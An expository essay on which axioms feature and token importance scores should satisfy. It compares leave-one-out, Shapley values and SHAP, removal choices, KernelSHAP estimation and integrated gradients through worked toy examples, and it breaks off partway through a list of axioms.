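# What Properties Should a Token or Feature Importance Ranking Satisfy?

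## Scores, rankings and what an axiom can settle

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a patient record, into an output, such as a sentiment score or a diagnosis. The computation can involve billions of numbers, so researchers who want to know what drove a particular output often ask the narrower question of how much each part of the input mattered. An *importance score* is the number a method assigns to a part to answer that question. An *importance ranking* orders the parts by their scores, usually by absolute size, so that a score of −5 outranks a score of 3.

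In a language model, the parts are often tokens, the words or word pieces that software splits a text into. In a model of tabular data, they are input features such as age or income. They can also be units inside the network, either single neurons or the internal "features" that researchers extract from groups of neurons. Each of these internal features responds to some recognisable pattern.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define a feature attribution method as any mapping that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d real numbers. This definition is broad enough to include a method that returns random numbers, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that two methods often rank the features very differently for the same prediction. The rankings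 can't be checked against correct answers, because nobody knows the "true" importance of a token apart from some definition of importance. One response is to write down exact properties, called axioms, that any reasonable score or ranking should have, and check the methods against those.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes three common methods for scoring tokens. Feature ablation replaces a token with a padding token, a blank normally used to fill out short inputs, and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from an input made only of padding to the real input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along the way. The third method uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model updates each token with information from other tokens.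 It picks the most influential attention head (one of many such mechanisms running in parallel) in the last layer and averages the weight that the other tokens place on each token. Ablation and integrated gradients treat the model as a function and compare its outputs, while the attention method uses weights from inside the model, so the methods rely on different mathematical objects and support different axioms.

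### A function with removable inputs

Consider a toy sentiment model that reads the three words "not", "good" and "film". Let g be 1 if "good" is present and 0 otherwise, let n do the same for "not", and let the output be

f = g(1 − 2n).

"Film" has no effect. The model outputs 1 for "good film", −1 for "not good film", and 0 for anything without "good" in it.

Scoring the words requires deciding what happens when one is missing. The *baseline* is the input that stands for "nothing present", here the empty text, with output 0. The *value function* v(S) gives the output when only the words in a set S are present. In this example, v(good) = 1, v(not) = 0 and v(not, good) = −1, and adding "film" to any of these sets does not change the output.

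A real model has no off switch for a word or for a patient's age, and the value function has to invent one. Sarpong and Commey set out three standard inventions:

- Replace the absent features with fixed baseline values.
- Draw the absent features from a reference distribution, ignoring the features that remain, and average the outputs.
- Average the outputs over inputs that share the features that remain, which is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

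The last two agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise. Drawing features independently can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a seven-year-old with a mortgage, on which the model's behaviour may mean very little. Conditioning avoids this but requires estimating the conditional distributions.

The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and integrated gradients gives each a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so it gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

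After fixing the value function, we still have to reduce it to one number per word. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. The two simplest summaries use a single change per feature. *Leave-one-out* removes feature i from the full input N and gives it the score v(N) − v(N without i). *Add-one* adds feature i to an empty input and gives it the score v(i) − v(∅). For "not good film", they give the following scores.

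| Word | Leave-one-out | Add-one |
|---|---|---|
| not | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| good | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| film | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Sum | −3 | 1 |

Leave-one-out ranks "not" first because deleting it changes the output from −1 to 1. Add-one ranks "good" first and ties "not" with "film", because "not" has no effect without a word to negate. Both columns use the same model, baseline and value function. Neither column sums to −1, the difference between the output and the baseline output.

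### What an order keeps and what it drops

Some uses of importance need only the order. A language model stores two vectors for every token it has processed, and this store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, save memory by scoring the tokens, keeping the top K and discarding the rest. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same tokens in the cache. Kim and Park give certain tokens, called attention sinks, a score of infinity so that they are always kept. This works because the scores are used only for ranking, though an infinite score would make no sense as a share of the output.

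Other uses need the scores themselves. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) prunes a large diagram of a model's internal features to those that cumulatively explain 80% of the effect on the output. Suppose four internal features score 4, 3, 2 and 1. The top two account for 70% of the total, so the rule keeps three. Squaring the scores to 16, 9, 4 and 1 preserves their order, but the top two then account for 83%, so the rule keeps only two.

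*XU-RS* (2026) explains how wide a range of probability a language model leaves around an answer. Its method produces a contribution for every coordinate of every token's vector, then combines these contributions in one way to rank tokens and in another to check that they account for the change in width. For the ranking, it squares a token's contributions, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a nonnegative score. For the check, it adds up the contributions with their signs intact. A token with contributions of 3 and −3 would add nothing to the signed sum but get a ranking score of about 4.2, so the ranking scores are not supposed to sum to the change in width.

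The sign causes problems in the toy model too. By absolute size, leave-one-out ranks "not" above "good" above "film". Sorting the signed scores from highest to lowest reverses that order and puts "film", the only word with no effect, first. We also have to decide how to handle ties. Add-one gives "not" and "film" the same score, which violates *totality*, the requirement that a ranking order every pair with no ties.

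Normalisation is a milder case. The *Evaluation Framework* study divides each set of token scores by the sum of their absolute values to put scores from different methods on a common scale. This changes the scores but leaves the ranking the same.

### A network as a weighted graph

The other mathematical object is a directed graph, which consists of nodes and links that run from one node to another. For neural networks, the links usually carry weights.

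In an *attention graph*, the nodes are tokens. An attention head produces a table in which row i, column j holds the attention weight from token i to token j. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats each entry as a link from i to j. The entries are never negative and each row sums to 1, so they can be used as the probabilities that a walker moves from one token to another. The share of time the walker spends on each token in the long run is that token's importance score. PageRank, which Google's founders designed to rank web pages, is based on the same idea.

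Indirect links can change which token ranks first. Erel and colleagues give a five-token example in which token 0 receives the most direct attention, so a simple column sum ranks it first. But token 0 attends mostly to token 3, which attends mostly to token 4. In the long run, a random walk over the attention weights spends the most time on token 4.

An *attribution graph* has internal features as its nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds such graphs by replacing parts of a language model with more interpretable components and tracing the computation on one prompt. A link's weight estimates the direct effect of one node on another, and some links end at the model's output. The calculation in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* freezes the network's nonlinear parts at their current settings, so the weights describe how small changes would travel through the network near that one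 input. The weights can be negative, so they can't be read directly as a random walker's probabilities.

Which requirements make sense depends on whether we score a function or a graph. An attention graph contains no output for its nodes' scores to add up to. A rule about what should happen when a node gains a link cannot apply to a function, because a function has no links. Two networks can also compute the same function, such as g(1 − 2n), with quite different attention weights. A method that scores the function must treat the two networks alike, but one that scores their attention graphs may rank them differently.

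### What axioms can do

Four axioms come up often on the function side. *Completeness* requires the scores to sum to the output minus the baseline output (game theorists call this efficiency). The *dummy property* requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the output. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for two features that play the same role. *Linearity* requires the scores for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their scores.

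For any given value function, the only scoring rule that satisfies all four axioms is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Graph theory has similar results. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) proves that PageRank is the only centrality measure, meaning a score for nodes in a graph, that satisfies its list of axioms, and that none of the axioms is redundant. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, call this the descriptive use of axioms, because the theorem shows what someone assumes by adopting the rule.

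Uniqueness theorems are easy to over-interpret. The Shapley theorem takes the value function as given, so it does not determine whether to pad a word out or average over its replacements. A theorem may also describe a different object from the one it is said to describe. Altman and Tennenholtz described an earlier theorem of theirs as a characterisation of PageRank, but Boldi and Vigna (2013) point out in *Axioms for Centrality* that it leaves out PageRank's damping factor, which sets how often the walker jumps to a random page, so it describes an older and simpler index. The theorem also covers only the order of the nodes, not their scores.

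Axioms also make it possible to prove that no ranking can meet a given set of requirements. Tennenholtz (2012), in *Reputation Systems*, proves that no ranking of agents by their votes for one another can meet three basic requirements at once, although relaxing any one of them makes a ranking possible. For feature importance, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, remain stable under retraining and order every pair of features. After such a proof, people can stop looking for a method that meets every requirement, but they still have to choose which one to give up.

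Boldi and Vigna propose axioms as necessary conditions, which any centrality measure should satisfy if it is to behave predictably, and they test eleven measures against three of them. They think it makes little sense to define centrality by axioms, since different measures serve different purposes. A reader who rejects an axiom still learns exactly which measures satisfy it, which is more useful than folklore about which measure is "fooled" by what.

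Easy cases cannot settle which centrality measure to use. Everyone agrees that the hub of a star-shaped network is its most central node, but Boldi and Vigna list six separate reasons for this, and each leads to a different measure. For example, the hub has the most links, lies closest to the other nodes and sits on the most shortest paths. Passing a test can also show very little about a measure's quality. If a measure gives every node the same score, for example, no node can lose rank when it gains a link.

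Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the usual axioms for features are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. They point out, among other things, that completeness without a fixed baseline leads to a contradiction. In the toy model, the scores for "not good film" must sum to −1 if the baseline is the empty text and to −2 if it is "good film", and no single set of scores can satisfy both requirements.

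With the baseline fixed at the empty text, leave-one-out satisfies most of the listed properties. Covert and colleagues observe that it has symmetry, the dummy property and linearity, and in the toy model it gives "film" a score of zero, as the dummy property requires. It fails completeness because its scores sum to −3 while the output is −1. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which word was most important, because dividing the scores by three gives −⅔, −⅓ and 0, which sum to −1 as required and leave the ranking unchanged.

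As a general rule, though, that repair violates linearity. If we add a second model that outputs 1 whenever "film" is present, the combined output for "not good film" is 0 and the leave-one-out scores are −2, −1 and 1. Rescaling these scores to sum to 0 turns them all into 0, but linearity requires −⅔, −⅓ and 1. If we drop completeness altogether, symmetry, the dummy property and linearity still allow a method that gives every word a zero in every model.

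## The view that importance is a fair share of the output

Leave-one-out and add-one give different results for "not good film" because a word's effect depends on which words are already there. Economists face the same problem when people earn money together and each person's contribution depends on who else has joined.

*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) works through a case with three players. Player 1 earns 300 together with player 2, player 3 or both. Player 1 alone earns nothing, and neither does any group without player 1. Leave-one-out gives player 1 the whole 300 and the others nothing, since either of them can leave without reducing the earnings. Add-one gives everyone zero. Shapley's solution has the players join in a random order and gives each one the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when they join. Player 1 joins first a third of the time and adds 300 otherwise,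 so their share is 200. Player 2 adds 300 only in the order 1, 2, 3, one of the six possible orders, and so gets 50, as does player 3.

To use this for attribution, we treat the features as the players and the value function v(S) as the earnings of the group S. A feature's importance is then its fair share of the output. The case for this view rests on four axioms. Each is hard to reject on its own, and only one rule satisfies all four.

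### The axioms and the formula

Let N be the set of n players and φᵢ(v) the share of player i in the game v. In symbols, the four axioms are:

- **Completeness:** the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ i) = v(S ∪ j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- **Dummy property:** if v(S ∪ i) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Linearity:** for any numbers a and b, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

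Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat completeness as part of the problem itself, because the task is to divide up the entire difference between two outputs. Symmetry prevents favouritism between features that play the same role, and the dummy property denies credit to features that have no effect on the output. Linearity needs more justification. Narahari gives the example of a cricket team whose prospects depend on the coin toss. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of their shares after winning it and after losing it, weighted by the probability of each. Similarly, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so a feature's score in the forest should be the average of its scores in the trees.

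The formula for the Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is player i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order, since they can line up in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

For "not good film", the six orders give the following marginal contributions.

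| Order of arrival | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| film, not, good | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−1** | **0** | **0** |

The scores now sum to −1, as completeness requires. "Not" ranks first, and "good" and "film" tie at zero. "Film" scores zero because it never changes the output. "Good" scores zero because adding it before "not" raises the output by 1, adding it after lowers the output by 1, and these effects cancel out. The axioms allow this tie because the dummy property requires a zero for a word with no effect but lets other words score zero too. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features relevant to a prediction sometimes score zero.

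### Why only one rule works

The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simple games in which the axioms determine every player's share. For any non-empty set T of players, the *unanimity game* of T assigns the value 1 to every group that contains all of T and 0 to every other group. Players outside T never change a group's value, so they get zero by the dummy property. Players in T all have the same role, so they get equal shares by symmetry. Those shares sum to 1 by completeness, so each player in T gets 1/|T|.

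Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are unique. We can find them by working up from the smallest sets, because the weight of T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. Linearity then determines every player's share in the full game, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The formula does satisfy them. For instance, the marginal contributions in any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too.

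The toy model f = g(1 − 2n) can be decomposed in the same way. It expands to g − 2gn, which is 1 times the unanimity game of "good" plus −2 times the unanimity game of "not" and "good" together. The first term gives 1 to "good", and the second splits −2 equally, giving −1 to each word. The totals are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", as in the table.

A sceptic might still object to linearity because it compares several games, while the user usually wants to explain one output of one model. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) describes another way to derive the Shapley value, using only the game itself and the smaller games inside it. Hart and Mas-Colell assign a number P(S) to every group S, with P(∅) = 0, and score players by leave-one-out on P instead of v. They require these scores to sum to v(S) in every group S. Only one P meets this requirement, and its leave-one-out scores are the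 Shapley values.

In the toy model, we can ignore "film". P(not) is 0 and P(good) is 1. The two leave-one-out scores for the pair must sum to −1, so [P(not, good) − 1] + [P(not, good) − 0] = −1, which makes P(not, good) zero. Removing "good" then gives it a score of 0 − 0 = 0, and removing "not" gives it a score of 0 − 1 = −1. So someone who likes leave-one-out but wants the scores to add up, for the full text and every shorter version of it, ends up with the Shapley value without assuming linearity. This may be the best argument for the fair-share view, though it still depends on wanting the scores to add up.

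### SHAP

Several researchers had used Shapley values to explain models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". They start from explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods already had this form. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs near one input.

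Lundberg and Lee claim that only one explanation of this form has three properties, which they call "local accuracy", "missingness" and "consistency". Local accuracy is completeness. Missingness means that anything missing from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency is strong monotonicity, which means that a feature's score does not fall if its marginal contributions all stay the same or rise. They relied on a theorem by Young, who had replaced linearity and the dummy property with a monotonicity condition, and they argued that his symmetry axiom was redundant.

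Lundberg and Lee's three properties do not single out the Shapley value unless symmetry is also required. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that we could always add the features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and score each by its marginal contribution. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, the third feature then gets 1 and the others get 0, although all three have the same role. This rule has all three properties, but the Shapley value gives each feature ⅓. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also gives a counterexample and proves that the theorem holds once symmetry is restored. Omitting symmetry matters little in practice, since few people would want to give it up.

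Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one story, three men win a dollar for each question the best scorer among them got right. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0, so they win $5, and the Shapley shares are $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score is 5 with a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1 when both are present. Fifty-two people answered the first problem and 30 answered the second, and their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the competing methods. These tests were small, and they asked people to assign credit, so they support Shapley values as a model of how people share credit but are weaker evidence about what people want from a ranking of a thousand tokens.

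### One formula, several sets of scores

Lundberg and Lee state their uniqueness result "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once someone has decided what the model receives when features are missing. They choose the conditional expectation (conditional removal). To make the calculation easier, they suggest assuming that the features are independent, which means drawing the missing features without regard to the rest (marginal removal).

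Sundararajan and Najmi collect many such variants and conclude that the differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one method. That is too strong, because the theorem settles how to divide the output once we have chosen a value function, although that choice can change the ranking.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model with two binary features that always agree in the data, and the model's output is the first feature. A third feature makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 3 points for a high income and 2 points for a clean repayment record. It ignores postcode, but everyone with a high income lives in the same postcode area and nobody else lives there. Half the applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a clean record.

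The model gives 5 points to an applicant with a high income, the matching postcode and a clean record, against an average of 2.5. For baseline removal, we compare them with one other applicant, who also has a clean record but has a low income and a different postcode. That applicant gets 2 points.

| How features are removed | Income | Postcode | Record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
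| Marginal | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |

Baseline and marginal removal both put income first, but only marginal removal gives the repayment record any credit. Conditional removal puts the record first and ties income with postcode, because learning either the income or the postcode reveals the other. Whichever of the two comes first in a random order therefore gets the full 1.5 points, and each comes first half the time. All three rows contain exact Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms for their own value functions.

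Janzing and colleagues favor marginal removal for a causal reason. A program's inputs cause its output, so an input's importance should depend on what happens when we set that input by hand and leave the others alone. Setting the postcode by hand would not change anyone's income, so it could not change the bank's decision. Conditional removal gives the postcode credit because of a pattern in the population rather than a fact about the model. They therefore believe Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was conceptually better than the definition it was meant to approximate, and they object to later attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

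Many researchers disagree. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent, partly because computing them involves unrealistic inputs like the seven-year-old with a mortgage. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and marginal removal put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

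I don't expect either side to win outright, because they answer different questions. A score of 0.75 is a sensible measure of how much the applicant's postcode tells us about the model's output. But the bank's model does not use postcodes, so the same score would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether it does.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another option, which is to fill in the missing features according to their causal relationships in the world. If a high income causes people to move to the expensive postcode area, setting the postcode leaves income unchanged and the postcode scores zero. If living in the area causes the high income, the postcode scores 0.75 again. This approach requires knowledge of the causes, which the model and its training data may not provide.

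Users can also benefit from choosing the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan by comparing the applicant with a baseline with the same age and other fixed characteristics. Those features then score zero, and all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and everyone who reads the scores has to know what it was.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the fair-division problem does not match what people use the scores for, and it recommends Shapley values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The bank example supports at least part of this criticism, because we have to know what the score is for before we can choose a row of the table.

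### Which axioms survive for the model

An axiom that holds for the value function v may not hold for the model f. In the bank example, the model ignores the postcode, but under conditional removal the postcode still affects v, because knowing only the postcode changes the expected output from 2.5 to 4. The Shapley value therefore violates the dummy property for f, even though it satisfies the property for v. Users generally care about f, so Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms for the model and check them again.

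| Axiom, restated for the model | Baseline removal | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | Holds relative to the average output | Holds relative to the average output |
| Dummy property | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds | Can fail if each model is scored only on the features it uses |
| Symmetry | Holds if the two features also have equal baseline values | Can fail if the features have different distributions | Can fail if the features have different distributions |

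Scores based on conditional expectations can violate linearity when each model is scored only on the features it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi add a model that uses only y to one that uses only x, score each model on its own feature, and find that the score of y in the combined model is not the sum of its earlier scores. If we score both features in all three models, with the same data distribution, linearity holds, because a conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations. But then a feature can get credit in a model that ignores it, which violates the dummy property. Linearity can also fail when someone scores each tree in a forest separately, and Sundararajan and Najmi found large failures with just two shallow trees.

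Symmetry fails for a less worrying reason. Let f = x + y, where x and y are independent and each is 1 or 2. Suppose x equals 2 with probability p and y equals 2 with probability q. At the input (2, 2), x scores 1 − p and y scores 1 − q under both marginal and conditional removal. The model treats x and y alike, but the rarer value gets the higher score. Janzing and colleagues reply that we should want this, because the scores explain why the output differs from the average, and a value farther from its own average explains more of that difference. I find this convincing, although it means the score measures how unusual a feature's value is as well as how the model uses it.

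Conditional removal can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = 100x + y when the data contain only the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal numbers. Raising y always raises the output, but the conditional Shapley score of y is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). In these data, x is always 1 when y is 0, so conditioning on y = 0 raises the expected output, and the method credits part of that increase to y.

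They found similar problems in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The model ignores seven of the features. Baseline removal gave all seven a score of zero, but conditional removal, calculated directly from the training data, gave them non-zero scores. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data made this worse by giving all ten features identical scores. With noise, no two patients share an exact value, so knowing any one feature identifies the patient and reveals the whole output. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit. Averaging over similar patients makes this less severe, but there is no obvious rule for how similar they should be.

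Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline removal, partly because they can prove a uniqueness theorem for it that applies to the model itself. When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms. Adding two conditions leaves only the baseline version. The first is that changing a feature's units must not change its score. The second is that if the model's output never decreases as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Replacing the second condition with another leaves only integrated gradients instead.

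### Exact values and estimates

The axioms hold for exact Shapley values, which are rarely practical to compute because they require the model's output for every subset of the features. Three words have 8 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and 100 words have about 10³⁰. Some models allow shortcuts. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For most other models, Shapley values have to be estimated.

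Their main estimator, KernelSHAP, treats the scores as the unknown coefficients in a linear regression. It tries to predict v(S) − v(∅) by adding up the scores of the features in S, and gives each set the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Sets with very few or nearly all of the features have the most weight. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. With every subset in the regression, the result is exactly the Shapley value. With only some of the subsets, it is an estimate.

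A small sample can produce strange results even in the toy model. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only the sets {not}, {good} and {good, film}, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 1. With three words, all the sets it can draw have equal weight. The best-fitting scores that sum to −1 are −1 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "film". Their total squared error is 2, compared with 3 for the true Shapley values. So "film", which has no effect on the output, ties for first place by absolute size. Completeness still holds, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

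Sampling random orders of the features breaks different axioms. A word with no effect gets zero in every order, so its estimate is exactly zero. If every feature is scored on the same orders, the estimates sum to the correct total. But symmetry can fail. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, a single order gives one feature 0 and the other 1. If we draw separate orders for each feature, completeness can fail too. These errors shrink as the number of orders grows.

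Lundberg and Lee compared the estimators on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders did to reach the same accuracy, especially when they added a penalty that pushes small scores towards zero. They still used 50,000 samples when they applied it to images of handwritten digits.

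More samples do not remove every kind of error. Marginal removal requires an average over replacement values for each set, and conditional removal requires an estimate of a distribution that is usually unknown. If that estimate is wrong, KernelSHAP converges to the exact Shapley values of the wrong game. Deep SHAP, a faster method that Lundberg and Lee designed for neural networks, can also be wrong because it applies the Shapley value one layer at a time and combines the results. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by analogy. The Shapley values for x₁x₂x₃ are ⅓ each, but if a network first multiplies x₁ and x₂, this procedure gives them ¼ each and gives x₃ ½. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets ½ instead.

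### Shares for the tokens of a language model

For language models, the shares are harder to compute and the value function is harder to choose. A prompt of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰ subsets. If we sample 10,000 of them and average over 100 replacement texts for each, one explanation takes a million runs of the model. A prompt with half its tokens missing is also unlike most of the model's training data.

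*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to models that answer questions about images. The players are the tokens of the question and the visual tokens that represent the image, and a component called an imputer determines what replaces the missing ones. Completeness means that the shares sum to the change in the output, so we can compare the question's total share with the image's. This comparison would make little sense with leave-one-out scores. It is subject to any sampling error and also depends on the imputer, since replacing the image with a blank one can give different totals from replacing it with a random photograph.

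The method also lets the value function convert the model's raw output into the quantity to be divided, and the choice of conversion can affect the ranking. Suppose either of two tokens alone raises the probability of an answer close to 1, so both together raise it only slightly more. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out probabilities near 1, their joint effect is larger, and each token's share relative to the rest of the prompt can change.

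*TokenShapley* (2025) scores the tokens of a source text by their contribution to each token of a language model's response. It avoids sampling subsets by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, which stores the source tokens in a database and predicts a response token from the most similar entries. An algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values for this kind of model in polynomial time, so the running time grows as a fixed power of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each additional one.

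The scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour model, but the language model produced the response. If the language model relied on a token that the nearest-neighbour model ignores, the token gets a score of zero, and all four axioms still hold for the game that *TokenShapley* solves. KernelSHAP queries the real model but has error from sampling subsets. *TokenShapley* avoids that error, but its accuracy depends on how well the nearest-neighbour model imitates the language model. Checking completeness will not detect either kind of error, because each method's scores sum correctly for the game it solves, however large the error is.

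## Fair shares computed from gradients, and the methods that break the axioms

Estimating Shapley values takes many runs of the model. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients, which divides the output among the features with less computation. The method gradually moves all the features together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way.

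### A straight path from baseline to input

The gradient of a model F is the list of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast the output changes as one feature moves and the others stay put. If x′ is the baseline and x is the input, the straight path between them is γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) dt.

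In other words, we average the feature's gradient along the path and multiply by the distance the feature moved.

In the toy model f = g(1 − 2n), integrated gradients scores each word by averaging its gradient along the path from the empty text to "not good film", where g and n both equal t. The gradient for "not" is −2t, which averages −1. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2t, which averages 0, and the gradient for "film" is 0 throughout. These scores are the same as the Shapley values. The gradients at the start of the path (0 for "not" and 1 for "good") are the add-one scores, and those at the end (−2 and −1) are the leave-one-out scores.

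Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the output changes at the rate

dF/dt = Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ′).

Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left side gives F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The scores therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is the fundamental theorem for line integrals applied to F.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak for the theorem, because the model may not be differentiable anywhere on the path. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives on the line x₁ = x₂, so integrated gradients is undefined for the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for models with a bounded rate of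 change that are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

Scores can also jump near such a line. For the same function, moving from (1.001, 1) to (1, 1.001) shifts all the credit from x₁ to x₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that scores can be this sensitive in networks with max functions or ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0). It also proves a limit on how fast the scores can change when the gradient changes smoothly.

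Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one, and they recommend checking the total. With 20 points, their formula gives −1.05 for "not" and −0.05 for "good" in the toy model. The total is off by 10%, and "good" no longer ties with "film".

Language models represent each token as a vector, so a token's score is the sum of the scores of its coordinates. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero vector as the baseline. They argue that it works, even though it doesn't correspond to any word, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

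### When integrated gradients and Shapley values differ

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) compares the Shapley value with integrated gradients on products of powers, using a baseline of zero. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the Shapley value gives each feature half the output. Integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the powers, so x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101. The toy model expands to g − 2gn, where every power is 1, so the two methods agree.

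Replacing g with g⁴ in the toy model doesn't change the output for any possible text, since 0⁴ = 0 and 1⁴ = 1, so the Shapley values stay the same. But integrated gradients now gives −0.6 to "good" and −0.4 to "not", which reverses their ranking. The difference comes from points where "good" is partly present, which no text can produce. This is a weakness for anyone who only cares how a model handles text. Shapley values have a milder version of the problem, since they also use unrealistic inputs.

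Integrated gradients and the Shapley value sometimes give different answers, with neither clearly better. Sundararajan and colleagues, who call the choice "somewhat subjective", consider min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1 because x₁ is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

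Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with completeness, linearity, the dummy property and three further axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Symmetry preservation:** if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

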